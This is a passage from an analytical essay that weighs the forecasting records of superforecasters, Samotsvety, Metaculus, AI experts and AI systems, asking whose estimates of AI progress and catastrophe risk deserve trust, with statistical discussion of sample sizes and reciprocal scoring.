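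Since then, Metaculus has mainly tested people against AI systems. The people are a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records. In the last quarter of 2024, the Pros and the best AI system answered the same 96 questions, and Metaculus fixed its method of analysis before it knew the answers. The AI system scored −8.9 against the Pros, where zero means equal accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −18.8 to 1, so Metaculus could not rule out a tie even with that many shared questions. The Pros had a clear lead in the first two quarters of 2025, when the AI team scored −17.7 (interval −28.3 to −7.0) and then −20.0 (interval −28.6 to −11.4).

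The Pros still led the AI systems in the most recent results, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, though the AI systems are close to the Metaculus community in accuracy. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander extrapolated Metaculus's data to July 2026 and put the best AI systems at about 31 points and the top Pros at 36.

Metaculus's Pros have the strongest record on the platform, but its forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the whole community. The Pros' results therefore don't show that those forecasts are accurate.

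Metaculus and Good Judgment once planned to compare their forecasters directly. Metaculus (2022) announced that its Pros and a group of superforecasters would answer the same ten questions on technology, development and social progress, looking from one to 100 years ahead. Neither organisation seems to have published scores, and ten questions would have been far too few to rank the two groups.

### How many shared questions a verdict needs

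Suppose two groups answer the same questions, and one is truly better by 0.02 in average Brier score. Suppose also that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it could be much larger than 0.02 and could favor either group. Both numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Samotsvety and the superforecasters.

Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*. For an 80% chance of finding a significant gap at the usual 5% level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the 80% chance). So

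0.02 = 2.8 × 0.2/√*n*, which gives √*n* = 28 and *n* = 784.

Smaller contests do much worse:

| Shared questions | Chance that the better group scores better | Chance of a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 6% |
| 50 | 76% | 11% |
| 100 | 84% | 17% |
| 200 | 92% | 29% |
| 780 | 99.7% | 80% |

On these assumptions, the less accurate group would win a fifty-question contest like Alexander's about a quarter of the time. One question like Lifland's on Ukraine, where the penalties differed by 0.40, would shift the difference between the groups' fifty-question averages by 0.008, or two-fifths of the true gap.

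The number of questions needed depends heavily on the true gap and the standard deviation. If the gap is 0.04, about 200 questions are enough, but if it is 0.01, more than 3,000 are needed. Halving the standard deviation also cuts the number to about 200. Two groups that usually give similar forecasts will have a small standard deviation, but the gap between them is likely to be small too.

Real questions are not independent either. The winner of Alexander's 2022 contest thought others were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He adjusted his answers to all of those questions together. He said he would have done much worse if Russia had not invaded, so his success on several questions came largely from one correct judgment.

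If the questions come in clusters of ten and the differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2, the number of questions needed rises from 784 by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 2,200. At the Good Judgment Project's pace of about 500 questions in four years, even 784 would take more than six years.

### AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench

Two skilled sources can remain impossible to separate by accuracy even after far more effort than anyone has put into comparing Samotsvety with the superforecasters. One example comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs to score AI systems and people on two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from data series such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters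 on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

For Cassi's system, the *p*-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to one side about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the *p*-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. FRI noted that many confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. But a high *p*-value doesn't establish parity, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

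Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Its *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* estimated that about eight superforecasters answered each question, compared with at least sixteen in the company's work for clients. These are good reasons to think the test understates what superforecasters can do. FRI had already acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

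Good Judgment also thought that the answers to some of the market questions were too easy to look up, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

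As counter-evidence, Good Judgment pointed to the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision of September 2025. Superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, and one side picked this case too.

Dominus (2026), a forum user, found in the reanalysis *The Copier Line* that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, while AI systems had answered up to 3,076. No question was in both sets, so FRI compares each forecaster with the market price on the questions they answered. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 in Brier score (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403).

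The difference between the two is 0.0047. If the two results are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from a superforecaster lead of about 0.02 to a Cassi lead of about 0.03. Good Judgment had celebrated a superforecaster lead of 0.02 over the best AI system in April, and the July results don't rule out a gap that large.

The published ranking can also mislead people who follow it over time. ForecastBench converts scores to an index on which higher is better. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to newer, harder questions, which raised the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, a figure used in the conversion.

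FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Having both sides answer the same questions at the same time would remove the worst flaw in the comparison, but it might still not show which side is more accurate. The interval for the superforecasters implies that their per-question advantage over the market price had a standard deviation of about 0.065, much less than the 0.2 in the illustration, probably because they could see a recent price. If the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters varied by the same amount, confirming a true gap of 0.0047 would still take about 1,500 shared questions.

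## Which group has forecast AI better?

Neither group has a proven lead on ordinary questions, but one could still be better at forecasting AI. Many AI forecasts made since 2021 can now be checked, and they show that the XPT superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. It is harder to tell whether the high-estimate group did better, because hardly anyone in that group answered the same questions at the same time.

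### The XPT questions with known answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published accuracy results for the 38 XPT questions (out of 172) whose answers were known by mid-2025. These questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI reported accuracy in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely individual participants' scores varied.

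The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters scored almost the same as experts answering questions in their own fields. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

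FRI also tested two rules that need no judgment, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would move a typical participant to the 84th percentile. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

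Cautious forecasters score well on questions like these, whatever the reason for their caution. Two groups could therefore have nearly equal scores overall but very different scores on AI, where a great deal changed.

### How superforecasters and experts did on AI

Four of the AI questions concerned well-known tests. Three were about MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

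| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The experts gave the Olympiad result about a 1 in 12 chance, and the superforecasters gave it about a 1 in 43 chance.

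The four ratios multiply to about 65. If the results were independent, a reader who started with no preference would end up 98% confident that the experts' forecasts were the better ones. They are not independent, because the same advances in large language models lie behind all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, a typical ratio of about 2.8 is the right factor, and the reader's confidence should be only 74%.

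The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters seem to have generally expected slower technological change than the experts did, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. Expecting slow change probably makes them more accurate on most questions, so their good records elsewhere are a poor guide to how well they will forecast a technology that is changing unusually fast.

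FRI compared XPT superforecasters with XPT experts and did not score Samotsvety. Someone who defers to the group with the better AI record in this study would adopt the AI experts' 3% for extinction, not Samotsvety's 25% for takeover.

The XPT forecasters also did poorly on some inputs to AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, whom Lifland put in his top tier of sources, had forecast how much computing power a dollar would buy. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, both her forecast and the XPT's had already turned out wrong, but hers was certain to end up closer, and the estimate at the time was outside the XPT's 90% range. The XPT forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was also wrong. Cotra may not have done any better on that question, since her figure for 2025 was still much higher than the estimates at the time.

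The next large batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Metaculus and the benchmark forecasts of 2022

In a separate experiment that began in August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks as of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, and the actual score was about 50%. One XPT participant cited this result as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

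Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and described the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The true score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither result surprised him much. Metaculus's forecasts were slightly higher than his, and he judged that they had done a little better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their predicted range, even though they had an extra month of information.

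The XPT's forecasts were for 2024 rather than 2023, so Steinhardt could not score them directly. He used Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the actual results. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the XPT's AI experts, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU.

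Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. Two benchmarks are very little evidence, and Metaculus, which he included in the ranking, was also the standard for judging the XPT. But FRI later also found that the XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters, this time using the real outcomes.

Expertise alone doesn't explain the ranking. Steinhardt admits that he and the experts he talked to underestimated progress in the first year, possibly by more than the forecasters did. He thinks experts improved partly because they were making formal predictions with some money at stake instead of giving informal opinions. Hypermind's poor result may also be partly due to the platform. A commenter who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT recalled that Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, and suspected that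 displaying the current score led less informed forecasters to predict values too close to it.

Metaculus has also analysed its forecasts on AI questions across the whole site and found that they clearly beat naive baselines. A critic had claimed that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were close to chance, and Metaculus replied that looking at only a small subset of the questions could produce that result. However, Metaculus was assessing itself, and naive baselines are easy to beat.

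On this evidence, Metaculus and the XPT's AI experts have both forecast AI better than the superforecasters have. Both also put the long-run risk above the superforecasters' figures and well below Samotsvety's. The AI record is therefore some reason to move up from 0.38%, but not to go as high as 25%.

### A survey of people worried about AI

A larger test of people with high estimates comes from AI Digest, a website on AI trends that Lifland co-founded. It asked people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were recruited through X and the site's newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and Lifland's AI Futures Project.

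About three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected such machines by 2030. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

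| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
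| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error to nearly 13 points. Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, partly because some thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests. They overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score.

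Across the five benchmarks, the 80% ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, which is consistent with excellent calibration. Only 127 to 149 people gave valid ranges for each benchmark, though, and because everyone forecast the same five results, a few lucky ones could make the whole group look calibrated.

Some forecasts also benefited from an announcement made while the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best known FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

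Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. The starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was out of date, and $6.4 billion would have been better. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within the year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from $6.4 billion, their growth estimates would have given at most $19.2 billion.

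Their forecasts of OpenAI's own danger ratings were mixed. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives these forecasts an average Brier penalty of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Although these forecasters were alarmed about AI, they underestimated how quickly OpenAI would raise its ratings.

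Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than people who expected them by 2030 (mean score 0.059 against −0.014), but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Epoch AI did not compare the accuracy of people with different risk estimates. Such a comparison would be possible because about 100 respondents put the risk at 10% or less, although even they may have been far more worried than the typical XPT superforecaster.

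These results can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' errors in the XPT, because AI Digest's respondents were forecasting about a year ahead, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, while the XPT's forecasters were forecasting two or three years ahead from 2022. The survey does show that people worried about AI can forecast benchmarks accurately about a year ahead, which counts against the suspicion that they are worried because they believe every claim about AI. Two people with longer track records also did well. Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, a superforecaster who puts AI risk higher than most of his peers do, came fourteenth.

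### The forecasts in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland was a co-author. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, progress predicted to take a year would take about eighteen months.

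The exact figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors thought computing power was a weaker indicator of how capable AI had become, so they preferred to average by category, which produced a lower figure for their own scenario.

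AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Its authors also decided that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions also held up, such as the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

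METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. This "time horizon" grew on schedule or well behind it, depending on which prediction is used. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

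The authors revised their grading later in 2026 and put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but they had also changed the list of predictions, dropping several, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. In the same revision, they judged that the scenario's account of China in mid-2026, in which the government consolidates the country's AI projects, was more of a miss.

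The authors graded their own work both times, though many of the outcomes are public numbers that anyone can check. A scenario also differs from a forecast. Lifland said on AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview podcast about AI risk, that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted a less likely story in exchange for more detail. Lifland himself expected slower progress, and at the time of the first grading his median date for the full automation of coding was in the early 2030s.

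In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then listed some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but Alexander was introducing their joint project and chose this example after it had succeeded.

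Overall, the superforecasters' AI forecasts from 2022 were much too slow, and *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast. Predicting eighteen months for progress that takes about two years looks like a smaller error than giving a 1-in-43 chance to an event that happened. However, *AI 2027* was written in 2025, when there was far more recent progress to extrapolate from, and most of its predictions were for the following few months.

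### What is missing from Samotsvety's record

Samotsvety's defenders say its record covers questions closer to AI, but this is hard to check. When Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced *AI 2027*, they noted that Lifland was first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER), but that leaderboard covers other subjects besides AI. One of his best-scoring questions, on Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, was mostly about whether regulators would allow the merger.

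Samotsvety doesn't seem to have published scores for AI questions alone, and no one has compared a Samotsvety group forecast for MATH, MMLU or the Mathematical Olympiad with the XPT's. So the evidence that it forecasts AI better comes from individuals, chiefly Lifland, and from people who share its level of concern. The other ten members who contributed to the 25% estimate might not have done as well as he did.

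*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with results recorded separately for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Including Samotsvety in such a tournament would directly test the group's claim.

### Whether superforecasters have caught up

Superforecasters now expect AI to progress about as fast as experts do. In 2025, when FRI began its regular LEAP surveys, the two groups already agreed on most questions, and where they differed the experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026 the superforecasters were slightly ahead on several measures, according to the Forecasting Research Institute:

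| Question, April and May 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Chance that most panellists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |

Panellists also forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between the groups by about half.

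Agreeing with experts doesn't make the superforecasters right. METR's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both groups' forecasts for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away. The Forecasting Research Institute said in an earlier report on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

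The panel may not include the same superforecasters as the XPT, and it uses a less demanding definition of AGI, so it is hard to say exactly how far any one person's forecast has moved since 2022.

It is much less clear that superforecasters have raised their estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in May and June 2026, but its summary gave only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' 70% forecast for a far smaller disaster doesn't show whether they have become more worried, because the XPT had no comparable question.

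Two other results suggest that people can expect faster progress without becoming much more worried. In the spring survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Experts' risk estimates also don't seem to have risen. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in 2022, and the LEAP experts later gave 2% to 10%, depending on the speed of progress. But the LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may always have been less worried than AI specialists, so the specialists' estimates could still have risen.

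### How much errors about speed matter for risk

Underestimating the speed of AI progress counts against a low risk estimate only to the extent that the estimate depended on slow progress. FRI's survey after the tournament helps to measure this dependence because it asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, Hadshar reports. This should be compared with 0.225%, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI among the 78 superforecasters who answered this survey, rather than with the whole group's 0.38%. The assumption therefore raised their estimate to about 4.4 times its original level. The real effect may be smaller, because the question that assumed AGI covered extinction from any cause.

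A superforecaster who has merely become more confident in early AGI should move less than that. In 2022 their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. If 0.225% is an average over futures with and without AGI by then, and the risk is 1% with it, the risk without it must be about 0.11%:

0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%.

The 2026 forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. If that rises to 60% by 2070, the overall risk becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%. This figure is rough because medians don't combine exactly and the two surveys defined AGI differently. But it suggests that correcting the superforecasters' timelines would roughly triple their risk estimate and still leave it below 1%.

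The same survey shows how much of the gap between superforecasters and experts comes from timelines:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming the same arrival date for AGI reduces the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' only from about nine to six. Extending the forecast period by a century reduces it much more, because the superforecasters' estimate triples and the experts' hardly changes. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how soon a disaster would follow AGI, although the later date also leaves more time for extinction from other causes. Only 21 to 23 experts answered, so a few people could have changed the experts' medians noticeably.

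A defender of the high estimates could object that "AGI by 2070" is too mild an assumption, because it covers arrival in 2069 as well as in 2029, and a sudden arrival might be much more dangerous. LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt, and the experts' median for an AI catastrophe was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. A superforecaster who also multiplied the 1% by five would get 5%. That adjustment is probably too large, since the 1% already allows for some early arrivals, but speed could still matter more than the 2070 question suggests.

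The superforecasters' errors are also weak evidence that they understand AI poorly, which would be a reason to trust them less on its dangers as well as its speed. The evidence is weak because the experts made the same kind of error, though to a lesser degree, and because FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk.

How much the errors matter also depends on why forecasters gave low estimates of AI risk. Some XPT teams argued that AI progress would stall without new breakthroughs, and events since 2022 have weakened that argument. Others argued that AI systems would have no ill intent, that people would keep them away from critical systems, or that regulation would work. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is little evidence for or against these last three arguments.

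In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, sceptics and worried experts looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. The two sides were about 20 percentage points apart, and the institute found that the answer to even one of the best questions could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

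## Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to 2100?

Anyone who adopts the superforecasters' 0.38% or Samotsvety's 25% because of their past scores, or who uses such scores to weight an average, is assuming that people who forecast the next year or two well also forecast 2100 well. But superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and Hadshar notes that nobody has evaluated them over a period this long.

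So much can happen in 75 years that the best forecaster may do no better than a careful beginner, in which case good short-term scores would be no reason to prefer either group. Short contests may also reward habits that make longer-term forecasts worse. Little changes in most years, so forecasters who always lean towards the status quo score well, but they may badly underestimate how much changes in a lifetime.

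### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

If short-run skill carries over, the better short-run forecasters should tend towards whichever view of AI risk is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for this tendency using the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It divided participants into quartiles by their accuracy on those questions and compared the quartiles' median estimates of each risk by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate.

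The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible. The result doesn't support claims that the best forecasters are either the calm ones or the worried ones.

The test could have missed a weak link between forecasting skill and risk estimates. If FRI scored all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck in the scores also makes any real correlation look smaller. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If skill explains 70% of the variation in people's scores on 100 questions, it would explain only 47% on 38 similar questions,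 and a correlation between skill and risk estimates would appear at about 0.69 of its true size (the square root of 0.47). The true correlation could then be as large as 0.22 in either direction. Even so, skill would account for only about 5% of the variation in risk estimates, so knowing someone's skill would do little to predict their view of the risk.

That calculation applies only to people like those in the tournament, who were already skilled or expert. A link across the whole population can be hard to detect in a group whose members have similar skill. Adding less skilled people wouldn't necessarily help. In FRI's survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was higher than the superforecasters' when people answered in percentages and far lower when they answered in odds. Greater skill would therefore seem to go with lower estimates in the first format and higher estimates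 in the second.

The questions were also poorly suited to the purpose, because few were about AI and many concerned rare events that didn't happen, which barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, so on those questions alone, accuracy might have correlated with greater worry about AI. But that correlation would have depended largely on one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

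### How reciprocal scoring works

FRI used reciprocal scoring for every XPT forecast about years after 2030. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method. The organisers recruit people with strong records, split them into two separate teams, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If people expect the other team to aim for the truth, their best strategy is to aim for it too.

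But people can also agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone says zero, nobody gains by changing their answer, and the same is true of the other two numbers.

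To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know someone like her is taking part. They also assume that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same answer by working hard. Under these assumptions, only 500 million can win. Expecting others to reach the same answer is reasonable for a question that careful research can settle, but people who have carefully studied AI risk disagree by a factor of fifty or more.

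Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten outcomes about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three payment schemes, each with five prizes of $100. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, whose forecasts were the target for people under reciprocal scoring. The table gives median errors in standard deviations, relative to the average for people paid by lottery. Lower numbers are better.

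| Who won the prizes | People | Error of central forecast | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Winners of a random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters closest to the real outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the central forecast, people under reciprocal scoring did as well as people paid for real accuracy (*p* = 0.40), but they did slightly worse on the full range of forecasts (*p* = 0.03). They clearly beat the people paid by lottery on both measures.

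This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, and that they lose little accuracy by predicting a panel's forecasts instead of the outcome. But the panel in this experiment was the most accurate group, so predicting its forecasts was nearly the same as predicting the truth. Nobody knows whether a panel's forecasts about AI in 2100 would be similarly close to the truth.

Karger and colleagues also used the method on a question with no observable answer. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. Their estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. However, agreement between teams with similar backgrounds is weaker evidence than a known outcome.

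### Whether good reciprocal scores indicate accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.002% for human extinction from AI by 2050, compared with 0.03% for all superforecasters. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.08%, compared with 1.1% for all AI experts.

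If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy, this is a reason to believe the low estimates. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who isn't worried can more easily predict the views of a group that mostly isn't worried either. Suppose the true risk is 20% and the group's median estimate is 0.4%. A participant who estimates 20% and guesses that the others will say 3% will get a worse score than one who estimates 0.4% and guesses 0.5%, even though the first is right about the risk.

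In their 2025 paper on a forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know one another's views because they are a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

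The paper that introduced the method describes a related problem, in which a forecaster who thinks her colleagues are biased may report what she expects them to say instead of what she believes. In the paper's model, her best answer is an average of the two, weighted by how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. If she believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1% and cares equally about both, she will say 5.5%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will say 1.9%. The XPT avoided this problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts.

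Karger and colleagues reply that expecting other forecasters to be biased is a poor strategy when they have strong track records, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on a broad range of questions. This is a good answer for elections or economic growth. For AI risk, it depends on short-run calibration carrying over to 2100, which reciprocal scores were supposed to help establish.

They also argue that a large team is unlikely to miss a relevant fact that someone on the other team knows. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the XPT participants mostly disagreed about arguments that both sides had already heard, and people can find an argument without being convinced by it.

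A better defence of the XPT finding is that participants had to predict both the experts and the superforecasters. Sharing the superforecasters' views wasn't enough for a high score, and predicting both groups well may require understanding both sides' reasons. The five top-scoring experts also gave much lower estimates than their own group did, so they weren't just assuming that other experts agreed with them, but five is a small sample.

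The lack of a correlation between risk estimates and real accuracy doesn't refute the finding either. If reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and −0.3 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy with risk estimates, their correlation would be only −0.09. FRI's test would probably have missed that. But if reciprocal scores were that weakly related to accuracy, they would be a poor guide to whom to believe.

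### Forecasts of up to 25 years

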